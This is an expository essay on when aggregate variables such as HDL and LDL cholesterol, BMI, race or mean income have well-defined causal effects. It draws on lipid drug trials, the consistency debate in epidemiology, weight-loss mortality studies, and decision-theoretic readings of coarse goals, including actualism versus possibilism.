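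### What remains of the idea that HDL protects

The premise that raising HDL protects the heart is now in serious doubt. People with low HDL do have more heart disease, so HDL is still useful for predicting risk. But drugs that raised it did not help beyond what their effect on LDL would explain, and neither did the LIPG variant. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS* (2025), a review of treatments aimed at HDL, attributes the benefit of earlier CETP inhibitors to lower levels of LDL and related particles, not to the rise in HDL. *Lipid management in type 2 diabetes and non-HDL-cholesterol* (2026) likewise concludes that anacetrapib probably worked by lowering non-HDL cholesterol. Writers on causation have been slow to notice this. In 2017, five years after dal-OUTCOMES, *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* still presented HDL's protective effect as the scientific consensus, citing the American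 Heart Association.

One defence of the idea that raising HDL cholesterol helps is that the level is heterogeneous, meaning that it can rise for different reasons. HDL particles pick up cholesterol from the arteries and carry it to the liver, so more cholesterol in HDL could mean that more is leaving the arteries or that less is reaching the liver. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS* suggests that CETP inhibitors may raise HDL cholesterol in the second way. If so, the trials tested a useless way of raising it and not the useful one.

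This defence is coherent but has little evidence to support it so far. In the AEGIS-II trial, patients received infusions of HDL's main protein after a heart attack to speed up the removal of cholesterol directly, but the infusions did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events at 90 days. If the benefit depends on the flow of cholesterol and not on the amount in HDL, HDL cholesterol is the wrong variable to raise, even if HDL particles are beneficial.

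### One LDL level, different effects on diabetes

In these trials, changing LDL has had much more consistent effects than changing HDL. Several ways of lowering LDL reduce coronary disease by similar amounts per unit, so lowering LDL has a nearly determinate effect on coronary disease. Its effect on diabetes seems to depend on the method used.

Berzuini and Bernardinelli cite 20 statin trials with 129,170 participants, in which starting a statin or raising its dose increased the odds of new diabetes by 12%. Variants in HMGCR that lower LDL are also associated with more diabetes, in people who may never have taken a statin, so the harm seems to come at least partly through the drug's intended target. Variants in PCSK9 carry nearly the same risk for the same reduction in LDL. This leaves several explanations open. Low LDL might itself promote diabetes, extra LDL receptors might let too much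 cholesterol into the cells that make insulin, or the variants in both genes might cause weight gain.

CETP inhibitors seem to have the opposite effect. *Lipid management in type 2 diabetes* cites a pooled analysis in which they reduced new diabetes by 16%. *Efficacy and safety of obicetrapib in patients with dyslipidemia* (2025) found a 12% reduction for obicetrapib, a newer and stronger CETP inhibitor, but the trials were short and had few cases. If these figures hold up, a statin and a CETP inhibitor could lower LDL by the same amount and change the risk of diabetes in opposite directions. Low LDL would then be unlikely to be the main cause of diabetes, unless CETP inhibitors have a separate benefit large enough to hide its effect. They might, since *Efficacy and safety of obicetrapib* suggests that high HDL improves the body's response to insulin. HDL may therefore affect the risk of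 diabetes even if it does not protect the heart.

### LDL cholesterol and the number of particles

Even for heart disease, LDL cholesterol may be too coarse a variable. It is the amount of cholesterol that LDL particles carry, which varies from particle to particle. Each LDL particle has exactly one molecule of a protein called apolipoprotein B (apoB), as do a few related kinds of particle that also damage arteries, so measuring apoB counts all of these particles.

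Suppose two patients each have 100 units of LDL cholesterol. One has 50 particles with 2 units each, and the other has 100 particles with 1 unit each. If the damage depends on how many particles enter the artery wall, the second patient is at greater risk. LDL cholesterol would then be a macro-variable, as total cholesterol is, and its micro-variables would be the number of particles and the average amount of cholesterol in each.

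Most treatments lower cholesterol and particle number together, so they don't show which of the two affects cardiovascular risk. In 2017, Brian Ference and colleagues studied people who had inherited both genetic variants that mimic a CETP inhibitor and variants that mimic a statin. These people had lower LDL cholesterol than their apoB would suggest, and their risk was in line with their apoB, which is a measure of particle number. This favours particle number as the cause, though it rests on the usual assumptions of studies that use genetic variants in place of drugs.

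In patients, obicetrapib lowers LDL cholesterol more than apoB. *Lipoprotein(a) in cardiovascular disease* (2026) reports pooled results from 2,356 patients, in whom 12 weeks of treatment lowered LDL cholesterol by 37.0% and apoB by 21.3%. *Lipoprotein(a) in Cardiovascular Diseases and Emerging Therapeutic Strategies* describes an earlier 12-week trial with a smaller gap, in which obicetrapib alone lowered LDL cholesterol by 45% and apoB by 34%. Based on the pooled results, obicetrapib should have the same benefit as a drug that lowers both measures by 37% if risk follows LDL cholesterol, but a little under three fifths of that benefit if risk follows apoB.

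Nobody yet knows how well obicetrapib protects the heart. Its manufacturer, NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), has assigned more than 9,500 patients to the drug or a placebo in the PREVAIL trial, which began in March 2022. As of August 2026 the results were still blinded, and a first independent review was expected in early 2027 (MarketBeat, *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears*). The company has reported 21% fewer cardiovascular events in BROADWAY, a one-year trial with 2,530 patients, but according to *Efficacy and safety of obicetrapib*, this trial was too small to measure such events reliably.

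European regulators approved obicetrapib for people with high cholesterol in September 2026, on condition that the company later submits PREVAIL's final results, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing. Doctors can therefore prescribe the drug for its effect on cholesterol levels before anyone has established how lowering cholesterol this way affects patients.

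PREVAIL should show whether obicetrapib works, but it can't show which measure matters, because the drug also more than doubles HDL and lowers lipoprotein(a), another particle linked to heart disease, by about 37%. A result better than apoB predicts could come from LDL cholesterol or from lipoprotein(a), and a worse one could come from a side effect. A clearer test would compare two treatments that lower apoB by the same amount but LDL cholesterol by different amounts, and that have as few other effects as possible.

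## Population studies of obesity and the dispute over well-defined interventions

Many studies of obesity and death involve no specific treatment, unlike cholesterol trials, which at least test a named one, such as simvastatin or corn oil. Researchers follow people of different weights for years and compare how many die. They usually measure obesity by body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A woman who is 1.65 metres tall has a BMI of 30 if she weighs about 82 kilograms and a BMI of 25 if she weighs about 68.

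Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argue that such studies do not ask a clear causal question. Suppose people with a BMI of 30 die at a higher rate than people with a BMI of 25, and the investigators attribute the difference to obesity. This implies a claim about what would have happened if the heavier people had had a BMI of 25, but the investigators don't say how those people would have reached that BMI. The woman could lose 14 kilograms by exercising, eating less, having surgery or taking up smoking. These methods may give her different chances of survival even if each brings her to exactly 68 kilograms. "The death rate if these people had a BMI of 25" therefore doesn't refer to a single number, so an estimate of it has no definite meaning.

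### The consistency assumption

The argument rests on an assumption that epidemiologists call consistency. Let Y(i) be the outcome that person i actually has, and let Yₓ(i) be the outcome she would have if X were x. The assumption is that

Yₓ(i) = Y(i) whenever X = x for person i

If a woman's BMI is 25, the lifespan she would have with a BMI of 25 is the lifespan she actually has. Investigators need this premise to use people who have a BMI of 25 as evidence about what would happen to others who reached it. Suppose a woman has a BMI of 25 because she cycles to work, and she lives to 85. If she had kept the same BMI by smoking, she might have died at 75. "Her lifespan with a BMI of 25" then has two values, and investigators can observe only one of them.

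*Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) explains that consistency allows people to receive different versions of an exposure, as long as the differences do not meaningfully change its effect on the outcome. If cycling and swimming affect survival equally, investigators can ignore which one a person does.

Investigators need two other assumptions, which *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (2022) defines. Exchangeability means that the groups being compared would have had the same outcomes, on average, under the same exposure. Investigators try to achieve it by adjusting for confounders. Positivity means that every level of exposure was possible for every kind of person in the study. Hernán and Taubman argue that both are harder to satisfy when consistency fails, so investigators may not even get a good estimate of the vague effect.

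In the Belgian study *The potential impact fraction of population weight reduction scenarios on non-communicable diseases*, Pelgrims, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2024) used surveys of 27,536 adults to build a model that predicts disease from BMI and other characteristics. They then lowered the BMIs and recalculated. The model predicts 32.3% fewer cases of diabetes if every overweight adult has a BMI drawn at random from the normal range, and 13.6% fewer if each of them loses 10% of their weight.

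Pelgrims and colleagues acknowledge that these scenarios specify an attribute but no behaviour. Their estimates assume that every way of lowering BMI has the same effect on disease, which they consider unlikely. They add that they cannot draw up a complete list of confounders, because different ways of losing weight have different confounders. People who exercise and people who have surgery, for instance, differ from the rest of the population in different ways. A complete list would also have to include genes, and some genetic traits may make everyone who has them obese. There would then be no thin people with those traits for comparison, which would violate positivity.

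Adjusting for more confounders also changes which intervention the estimate describes. The Belgian model compares people with the same physical activity, smoking and drinking habits. Any remaining differences in BMI must come from something else, such as diet or genes. The estimate therefore describes a reduction in BMI that leaves exercise unchanged, although a real weight-loss programme would probably include exercise. Pelgrims and colleagues think they may have underestimated the benefit for this reason.

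maj-biostat's *Paper 1*, a set of notes on Hernán and Taubman's article, describes two ways to keep a single estimate. One is to assume that all interventions on BMI have the same effect on mortality. The other is to imagine an intervention that changes the causes of BMI to match their distribution among people who are not obese. This second idea resembles the natural macro-intervention that Zhu and colleagues proposed for sums. The notes call the first assumption unlikely to be true and the second intervention unlikely to be feasible. No health service could give people the genes and childhoods of the thin population.

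### Pearl's defence of an ideal intervention

Judea Pearl, who introduced the do(X = x) notation, replied in a 2015 post on a UCLA blog, *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* He says do(obesity = x) refers to an imaginary, minimal change that sets obesity to x and leaves everything else intact, including the way the body responds to that level of obesity. It does not refer to diet, exercise or any other method. People cannot make this change, but in his view that does not make it vague. The effect of a diet is a separate quantity, written with do(diet = z), and one model can contain both.

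Pearl derives consistency as a theorem, so he does not need to assume it. In his models, the outcome is a function of the level of obesity and the background conditions. If a woman's obesity is already at level x, setting it to x does not change the function's inputs, so the outcome does not change.

He also argues that the ideal effect is worth knowing. The effect of smoking on cancer is a fairly stable fact about human biology, whereas the effect of banning cigarette advertising depends on how people in a particular place respond to advertisements. Knowing the effect of smoking can therefore help investigators predict the results of many policies. If smoking had no effect on cancer, for example, a government could conclude that a tax to discourage smoking would not reduce cancer rates.

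This is a good answer to the worry about side effects, which are no reason to deny that obesity has an effect of its own. But Pearl's theorem does not settle whether BMI is a suitable variable. It shows that consistency holds in any model where the outcome is a function of BMI, and the dispute is partly about whether such a model is true. Consistency would also hold in a model where heart disease is a function of total cholesterol, but that model would be wrong if LDL and HDL had different effects.

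Pearl partly anticipates this point by assuming that people can agree on which measurements characterize obesity. If those measurements included fat, muscle and waist size, setting all of them would be much less ambiguous than setting BMI. But doing so would replace the macro-variable with several micro-variables, as Dong recommends for total cholesterol.

Pearl compares obesity to the pressure in a tyre. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of air, yet drivers sensibly talk about the effect of pressure on how bumpy the ride is, because the air pushes on the tyre in the same way however the pressure got there. Whether a given BMI likewise has the same effect however a person reached it is a question about physiology. Pearl also asks why nobody complains that blood pressure is ill-defined, since drugs and diets that lower it have side effects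 too. The LDL trials suggest that doctors can treat a variable as having an effect of its own once several different ways of changing it have produced similar results.

### Whether anyone has to be able to intervene

Other critics fear that the demand for well-defined interventions limits what epidemiologists may study. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) argue in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* that the leading advocates of this demand in practice consider only interventions that people could carry out. The paper quotes Hernán's question, "What is the point of estimating a causal effect that is not well defined?"

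They reply that many obvious causes are beyond anyone's control. Heat waves cause deaths, for example, and being born with two X chromosomes causes lower salaries. What people can control also changes over time. Doctors regarded high cholesterol as a cause of heart disease before they had statins to lower it, and a rule against calling it a cause until then would have discouraged the research that made treatment possible.

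VanderWeele and others objected that this was a straw man, because an intervention does not have to be humanly feasible, only well defined. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce point out in *Authors' Reply to: VanderWeele et al.* (2016) that they had already said feasibility was not a logical requirement. But they maintain that much of the field's theory and teaching keeps to feasible examples, and they ask what makes an intervention well defined.

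In *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, VanderWeele calls setting X to x well defined for an outcome Y if, for each person, the statement that X = x, together with the state of the rest of the universe and the laws of nature, fixes a single value of Y or a single probability distribution over its values. The statement may leave details open as long as none of them would change Y.

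By this definition, feasibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for an intervention to be well defined. It may be impossible to alter a particular genetic variant, but it is fairly easy to imagine the variant being different with everything else the same. It is much harder to imagine a town being 40 degrees instead of 30 with nothing else changed, because the wind, the air pressure and the temperature of neighbouring towns might also have to differ. A patient can easily take a pill, but "she takes the pill" is ambiguous if it matters whether she takes it in the morning or the evening. Feasibility matters mainly for whether the answer is useful to a policymaker.

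Like Dong, VanderWeele treats a manipulation as more or less ambiguous depending on the outcome. Investigators can sometimes reduce the ambiguity by using a coarser outcome, such as whether blood pressure is above or below 130 instead of its exact value.

VanderWeele agrees with Pearl that an intervention can be purely imaginary, and with Hernán and Taubman that its description has to be specific enough. His position also avoids the main objection from Vandenbroucke and colleagues, since it does not exclude heat waves and chromosomes as causes merely because nobody controls them. A BMI of 25 may still not be specific enough, because it leaves open how much of a person's weight is fat or muscle.

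### Race, sex and income as causes

The dispute is sharpest over social causes, because a strict requirement for well-defined interventions could stop epidemiologists from saying that racism or poverty kills people. Sharon Schwartz, Seth Prins and colleagues asked in the title of a 2016 article whether the well-defined interventions assumption is "politically conservative". Schwartz and Prins also co-wrote *Inconsistent consistency* (Eisenberg-Guyot, Kezios and colleagues, 2025), which evaluates how applied epidemiological research handles the assumption.

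The statistician Paul Holland proposes the strictest rule, that only things that could be treatments in an experiment can be causes. This rule excludes race and sex, but Dong objects that it also excludes every other attribute, including a person's weight and many physiological states that scientists routinely treat as causes.

Dong nonetheless recommends that investigators avoid using race as a cause unless they first say what they mean by it. If race were biological, an intervention might change a girl's genes. But there is probably no set of gene variants that everyone of one race has and nobody else does, so it would be unclear which genes to change. If race includes a particular upbringing, the intervention has to change that too. And if a person's race depends by definition on her ancestors' race, changing hers means changing theirs. These interventions could have very different effects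 on, say, her income.

The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi tries to avoid the problem by imagining a society where two racial groups are alike in education, experience and every other cause of wages, yet one group earns less. He argues that race must be the cause. Dong replies that race in such a society would be much simpler than it is in ours, where racial groups differ in many ways that are hard to separate from race itself.

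This need not prevent research on discrimination. An experimenter can change what employers believe about an applicant's race by sending them identical job applications under different names, and then measure how that belief affects hiring. How the belief affects hiring is a narrower question than how race does, but it is fairly clear, and the answer could support a claim of discrimination.

The example of sex shows that the answer may depend on which effect investigators want to estimate. Dong supposes that the total effect of sex on a student's choice of subject is well defined, and so is the direct effect, which excludes anything due to sex bias. Investigators might be able to estimate the total effect, but they probably can't estimate the direct effect, because all their data come from societies where the bias exists.

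Income raises a similar problem because it also comes in different versions. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* (2024) argues that researchers should expect studies that define income differently to find different effects, even if the studies are unbiased and cover the same population. For instance, an extra 200 euros a month from a pension may affect a person's health differently from the same amount earned on night shifts. The paper also notes a strong argument that no exposure in epidemiology satisfies consistency in the strictest sense. It recommends that researchers state which kinds of income their estimates combine and how these are likely to differ.

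### Whether obesity itself is ambiguous

Dong is more favourable to obesity as a causal variable than to race. Exercise and dieting, the interventions in Hernán and Taubman's example, are side-path interventions, so different death rates after them don't show that obesity has more than one effect. To show that, one would have to find that excess fat leads to disease by significantly different routes in different cases, a question about fat tissue that Hernán and Taubman do not discuss.

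Hernán and Taubman recommend that research meant to inform policy focus on behaviour that people can change. Dong agrees that diet and exercise are likely to give more consistent results, but thinks obesity is still useful. It is easier to monitor in a population than everyone's eating and exercise habits, and a forecast of national death rates may need only a few causes of this kind. Knowing how obesity affects health can also help explain why a change in behaviour works.

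Dong's argument is stronger for body fat than for BMI. Like total cholesterol, a person's weight is a sum, made up of fat and everything else, including muscle. Two women of the same height could each lose 5 kilograms, one mainly from fat around the waist and the other mainly from muscle. Their BMIs would fall by the same amount, but the second woman might be worse off. Because losing muscle is one way to lower BMI, that difference would not be a side effect of her diet. BMI would then be heterogeneous with respect to mortality even if body fat were not.

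### Intentional and unintentional weight loss

Hendryx, Manson and colleagues (2025), in *Intentional Weight Loss, Waist Circumference Reduction, and Mortality Risk Among Postmenopausal Women*, provide some evidence on this. They studied 58,961 American women aged 50 to 79. Staff measured each woman's weight and waist at the start and again three years later. At the second visit, the women also reported whether they had lost at least 5 pounds in the past two years and, if so, whether they had meant to. The researchers then followed them for an average of 18.6 years, during which about half died.

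The table gives hazard ratios, which compare the death rate in each group with the rate among women whose weight or waist had changed by less than 5%. A ratio of 1.10 means a death rate 10% higher.

| Change over three years | All deaths | Cardiovascular | Cancer | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight down 5% or more, intentional | 1.05 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| Weight down 5% or more, unintentional | 1.54 | 1.40 | 1.43 | 1.69 |
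| Waist down 5% or more, intentional weight loss | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| Waist down 5% or more, unintentional weight loss | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.18 |

Intentional weight loss had little or no association with overall mortality (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.10), while unintentional loss was associated with a death rate about 50% higher. When the investigators ignored intention, the mortality ratio for weight loss was 1.33. That figure is an average over two very different groups, and it would be lower in a population where more of the weight loss was intentional. A doctor who mistook it for the effect of losing weight would advise her patients against losing weight.

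Illness could explain the gap between 1.05 and 1.54 even if losing weight had no effect on survival. Cancer, for example, can make a woman lose weight before it is diagnosed, and later kill her. Suppose a quarter of the women with unintentional weight loss had an illness that tripled their death rate, and the rest were as healthy as women with stable weight. The group's death rate would at first be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 times that of women with stable weight, close to the observed ratio.

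Hendryx and colleagues also think that unintentional loss probably reflects underlying illness. They excluded women with a history of most cancers, and their results did not change when they left out women who had diabetes or cardiovascular disease at the start. But these exclusions do not rule out the effects of undetected illnesses or illnesses that began during the next three years.

The kind of tissue lost could also contribute. Hendryx and colleagues suggest that some older women lose muscle or limb fat when they lose weight, and keep the more harmful fat around the waist. This would explain why intentional weight loss looks better when they measure it by waist (0.91) than by weight (1.05). Both explanations can be true, since an illness may kill partly by wasting muscle.

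The waist results suggest that BMI is heterogeneous, but they don't show it. The investigators analysed weight and waist separately, so they did not compare women who had lost the same weight and differed only in where they had lost it. Women who reduced their waists may also have had healthier habits. The label "unintentional" covered every woman who did not report purely intentional loss, including any who had dieted and also lost weight through illness.

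The study also compares methods among women who said they had lost at least 5 pounds on purpose. Relative to women who reported no intentional loss, the hazard ratio was 0.90 for diet alone, 0.92 for exercise alone, 0.83 for both, and 0.99 for a mixed group of other methods that included surgery, diet pills and smoking. Diet and exercise therefore look about equally good, whereas in Hernán and Taubman's example exercise leads to fewer deaths. But the women chose their own methods, and these figures do not compare women who reached the same BMI.

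Hendryx and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of randomized trials in which intentional weight loss reduced mortality among adults with obesity. Undetected illness is a poor explanation for that result, since randomization should make it about equally common in both groups. As with the cholesterol trials, though, the result applies only to the methods tested.

### Diet and surgery

Deaths take years to accumulate, so another approach is to compare what different methods of losing weight do to the body. *A metabolomic signature of weight-loss and its associations with BMI-linked diseases* (Sunderland, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared metabolites in blood samples from two British trials. Metabolites here include amino acids, fats and the particles that carry cholesterol. In one trial, people with type 2 diabetes lived on a formula diet of about 850 calories a day for three to five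 months, then gradually returned to ordinary food. In the other, people with severe obesity had one of three kinds of stomach surgery.

Of the 932 metabolites measured in both trials, 645 (69%) changed in the same direction after diet and surgery. If the directions were unrelated, about half should match. For 242 metabolites, both trials also gave strong statistical evidence of a change. Sunderland and colleagues consider weight loss the simplest explanation for these shared changes.

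They checked this with Mendelian randomization, using genetic variants that affect BMI. This analysis linked 165 of the shared metabolites to BMI, and for 162 of them the direction of the effect matched the trials. This supports the idea that BMI, or the body fat it stands for, affects these metabolites however it changes. But they tested only metabolites that had already responded alike to both methods, so the high rate of agreement is little evidence about the others.

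The other 287 metabolites changed in opposite directions, possibly because the method of weight loss matters, but there are several other explanations. Surgery patients lost 29.3 kilograms on average, compared with 11.1 for the dieters. They were also heavier and younger initially, and most gave their second samples after three years instead of one. The surgery trial had no group without surgery, so some of its changes may be due to ageing or other events. The diet programme also took patients off their diabetes and blood pressure drugs, which could affect metabolites independently of weight loss. Many of the 287 changes may also be too small to distinguish from chance.

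Even metabolites that respond to both methods may not affect every disease in the same way. In another genetic analysis, higher levels of LDL particles were associated with more heart failure but less osteoarthritis. If two methods led to the same BMI but different LDL levels, which one was better could therefore depend on the disease.

Surveys could reduce some of these problems by tracking new illnesses, muscle, waist size and the method of weight loss. But people choose their methods for reasons that also affect their health, and nobody can observe how long a woman would have lived if she had reached the same weight another way. Testing whether the method matters would require a trial that randomly assigns similar people to different methods and brings them to the same BMI.

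Such a trial might still not show why the method matters. Suppose investigators randomly assign older women to lose 5% of their weight by dieting, with or without strength training, and fewer women die in the group that trains. The training may have helped by preserving muscle, in which case BMI would be heterogeneous. Or it may have prevented fatal falls by improving the women's balance, which would be a side path. A doctor could recommend the training in either case, but only the first explanation would count against treating BMI as a cause of death.

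## What a goal to increase X leaves undecided

Suppose a village has ten households. Nine earn €10,000 a year and one earns €110,000, so the mean income is €20,000. The council's goal is to raise the mean to €21,000. Total income must rise by €10,000, but the goal doesn't specify who gets it. If the richest household gets it all, the other nine still earn €10,000. If those nine divide it equally, each earns about €11,100. The poverty line is €11,000, so nine households are poor in the first case and none in the second.

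Mean income is a macro-variable here, and the ten incomes are its micro-variables. The table lists five realizations of a mean of 21. For each, it gives the yield of a flat 20% income tax and the change in the village's total well-being if each doubling of a household's income adds one unit.

| How the mean rises to 21 | Nine households earn | Richest earns | Poor households | Tax | Change in well-being |
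|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The richest gets everything | 10 | 120 | 9 | 42 | +0.13 |
| Every income rises by 5% | 10.5 | 115.5 | 9 | 42 | +0.70 |
| Every household gets 1 | 11 | 111 | 0 | 42 | +1.25 |
| The other nine divide it | 11.1 | 110 | 0 | 42 | +1.37 |
| Nine lose 1 each, the richest gains 19 | 9 | 129 | 9 | 42 | −1.14 |

A uniform rise of 5% lifts nobody out of poverty, because 5% of 10 is only 0.5. The last row also meets the goal, although nine households out of ten lose money.

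Spirtes and Scheines's theory concerns predicting a manipulation's effects, not whether those effects are desirable. Extending it to goals is therefore an inference, which the village example illustrates but does not prove.

### Why the council wants a higher mean

Someone might want only a higher mean, for its own sake. Every realization in the table is then equally good. Few people can really hold this view about income. A councillor who would give up even one euro to have the money go to the nine poorer households rather than the richest wants something besides a higher mean.

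More often, people want a higher mean for the sake of some other goal. The realization then matters only if it affects that other goal. The village treasurer may want a higher mean because it brings in tax, and a flat tax yields 42 however the money is divided. But the realization matters to a councillor who wants a higher mean in order to reduce poverty, since the same rise can lift nine households out of poverty or none.

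Well-being is an intermediate case, because meeting the goal raises it as long as nobody loses money, but the goal doesn't determine by how much. An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assumes that extra money benefits people less the more they have, and that a given level of wealth is worth the same to everyone. Moving money from a richer person to a poorer one then increases total utility, because the poorer person gains more than the richer one loses. In the village, well-being goes up in every row where nobody loses money, but it goes up about eleven times as much when the nine divide the money as when the richest gets it all.

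The treasurer can ignore the realization only while tax is all she cares about. Suppose she also cares a little about poverty. The choice of row makes no difference to the tax, so even a weak concern about poverty should decide which row she chooses. In practice, she may choose by convenience instead. If a grant to the richest household requires one form and grants to the other nine households require nine, she may fund the richest household to save herself eight forms, leaving the other nine poor.

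A higher mean can also stand for several things that the council values, such as less poverty, enough tax, and nobody worse off, even if nobody believes that the mean causes them. Perhaps every household's income rose by the same amount in past years, so the mean was a convenient summary of how everyone was doing. The realization matters here whenever it affects any of these things, and councillors who agree about all the effects may still disagree about which realization is better. For example, if one poor household gets the whole 10, it earns 20 and the other eight stay poor. If every income rises by 5%, everybody gains but all nine stay poor.

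Decision theorists would say that a councillor who has only said she prefers 21 to 20 has incomplete preferences, since she hasn't ranked the different ways of reaching 21. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many decision theorists don't think rationality requires a complete ranking. Following Richard Jeffrey, most ask only that it be possible to complete the ranking without breaking any other rule of rationality.

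A coarse goal can fail even this modest requirement. Suppose a councillor believes that a higher mean income is always better, but also that a village of ten households earning 20 each would be better than one with nine earning 10 and one earning 120. The means are 20 and 21, so her beliefs rank the two villages in opposite orders, and no completion can satisfy both. She probably meant that a higher mean is better when other things are equal, but those other things include the nine households' incomes, which are also part of the mean.

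### Four readings of the goal

"Raising the mean is good" could mean that every way of raising it is good, that at least one way is good, that the expected result is good, or that the way someone would actually choose is good. Researchers in planning, decision theory and ethics have developed versions of these claims for their own purposes, but treating them as readings of one goal is an inference.

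Suppose the council must choose between raising the mean and taking 4 from the richest household to give 1 each to four poor ones. The transfer leaves the mean at 20 and lifts the four households out of poverty. Suppose also that the council cares only about poverty, and that a rise in the mean goes either entirely to the richest household or equally to the other nine.

| Reading | What decides it | Households lifted out of poverty | Better than the transfer? |
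|---|---|---|---|
| Every way is good | The worst way | 0 | No |
| Some way is good | The best way | 9 | Yes |
| The expected result is good | An average, here with a 25% chance of equal division | 2.25 | No |
| The way someone would choose is good | Who chooses, and why | 0 or 9 | It depends |

Computer scientists who write planning programs have to choose between the first two readings. A high-level action such as "get to the airport" has many refinements, which are more detailed sequences of steps that carry it out. In 2007, Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe proposed an "angelic semantics" that describes a high-level action by the set of states that at least one of its refinements can reach. A high-level plan then counts as a solution if some refinement of it reaches the goal, whereas an adversarial reading would require every refinement to reach it.

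The angelic reading lets a program commit to a rough plan before working out the details. Computing the exact set of reachable states can be hard, so Marthi, Russell and Wolfe use two approximations, one that includes only states the plan can certainly reach and one that includes every state it might reach. If the first contains a goal state, the program can commit to the plan. If the second contains none, the program can drop it. Otherwise, the program has to look at finer steps. In the village example, a program could establish that raising the mean can leave anywhere from zero to nine households poor. Because zero is possible, it could adopt the rough plan at once and decide later who gets the money.

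*Metaphysics of planning domain descriptions* uses the same idea for models that drop details, including the arguments of an action. If "give 10 to household 3" loses its household argument, it becomes "give 10", which no longer has a fixed outcome. Marking the missing choice as angelic means that the planner will get to make it.

Assuming that a rough plan will be carried out in the best way is reasonable when the planner who adopts it also fills in the details with the same goal. It isn't reasonable when the council adopts the goal and leaves the details to a treasurer whose only target is the mean. She isn't working against the council, so assuming she will choose the worst way of raising the mean would be too pessimistic, but she also has no reason to look for the best one.

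### Jeffrey's average

A council that doesn't know how the mean will rise could take an average. In Jeffrey's decision theory, people assign desirabilities to statements, including vague ones that could be true in several ways. If A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is

U(A or B) = (P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

Each way the statement could be true counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose the council sees a 30% chance that the mean will rise because the richest household gains 10, a 10% chance that it will rise because the other nine share 10, and a 60% chance of no change. If the mean rises, the expected number of households lifted out of poverty is (0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 9) / 0.4 = 2.25.

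Jeffrey assigns zero to a statement that is certain to be true, since learning it changes nothing. Before any news, the council expects 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.9 households to escape poverty. News that the mean has risen increases that expectation to 2.25, so it is good news, worth 2.25 − 0.9 = 1.35 households. But raising the mean is a worse plan than the transfer, which lifts four households out of poverty for certain. The average would favour raising the mean only if equal division accounted for more than four ninths of the probability of a rise.

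Under this rule, a coarse goal is never better than its best realization or worse than its worst. If the council can choose "raise the mean by sharing the money among the nine" just as easily as "raise the mean", the more specific option is at least as good. The council would then need another reason to prefer the coarse goal, such as the difficulty of specifying or enforcing the details.

The result also depends on which probabilities the council uses. The 10% and 30% describe how the mean is likely to rise if the council does nothing, much like the natural proportions in Zhu and colleagues' theory. Raising the mean on purpose may change them. If the treasurer would give the whole 10 to the richest household, the chance of equal division is zero once the council gives her the goal, and the expected number falls from 2.25 to 0. Someone who still used 2.25 would be confusing raising the mean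 with learning that it had risen.

### Professor Procrastinate

Sometimes people know fairly well how they or others would carry out a coarse plan. Moral philosophers disagree about whether that knowledge affects what they ought to do. The standard example, which Holly Smith published in 1978, is Professor Procrastinate. A student asks her to review a paper before a job talk. She could agree and write the review, but if she agrees, she won't write it. The student will get a first-rate job if she agrees and writes the review, a second-rate job if she declines and the student finds another reviewer, and no job if she agrees and doesn't write it.

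"Agree" is a coarse option that can be realized in two ways, one with the best outcome and one with the worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains that possibilists think she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Actualists think she ought to decline, because the outcome would be better if she declined than if she agreed. Possibilists judge "agree" by its best available realization, while actualists judge it by the one she would choose.

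Suppose that once the village council had the money, it would give in to the richest household. An actualist would advise it to make the transfer, which lifts four households out of poverty. A possibilist would say it ought to raise the mean, since it ought to raise the mean and share the money. If the council raised the mean without sharing the money, it would lift nobody out of poverty. But actualism seems to excuse the council, because of its own weakness, from helping five more households.

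Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave an influential defence of actualism in 1986. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes their distinction between evaluating options and choosing which options to evaluate. In their view, the right set of options depends on the exact question. The answer to "Should the council raise the mean?" can be no even when the answer to "Should the council raise the mean and share the money?" is yes.

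Those answers look inconsistent, because nobody can raise the mean and share the money without raising the mean. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) gives Jackson and Pargetter's reply to the same problem in Procrastinate's case. Procrastinate ought to say no only because she wouldn't write the review if she said yes. If she said yes and wrote it, she would no longer have an obligation to say no. So she can do something that satisfies all her obligations, and so can the council.

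The dispute matters for a common argument for coarse goals. A politician may say that we ought to have growth that benefits the poor, so we ought to have growth. This relies on a principle called normative inheritance, which says that if we ought to do something, we also ought to do anything it entails. Possibilists can accept the argument, because they think we ought to do each part of the best course of action. Actualists have to reject it in cases like the village, where it seems a bad argument if everyone knows the growth would go to the richest household.

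Possibilism gives less support to coarse goals when someone else carries them out, because possibilists ask what the agent herself can do. If the treasurer alone decides who gets the money, and the council can neither instruct nor persuade her, then the council has no way to share it. A possibilist, like an actualist, must then treat her likely choice as a fact about the council's situation. This is an inference from the definition of possibilism, but it suggests that the existence of a good way to raise the mean supports the goal mainly for people who will choose the way themselves.

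Both sides usually assume there is a fact about what someone would freely do. *Probabilism* offers an alternative for people who think the future is open in a way that rules out such facts. A council that can say only how likely it is to give in would have to weight the possible outcomes by their probabilities, which again gives something like Jeffrey's average.

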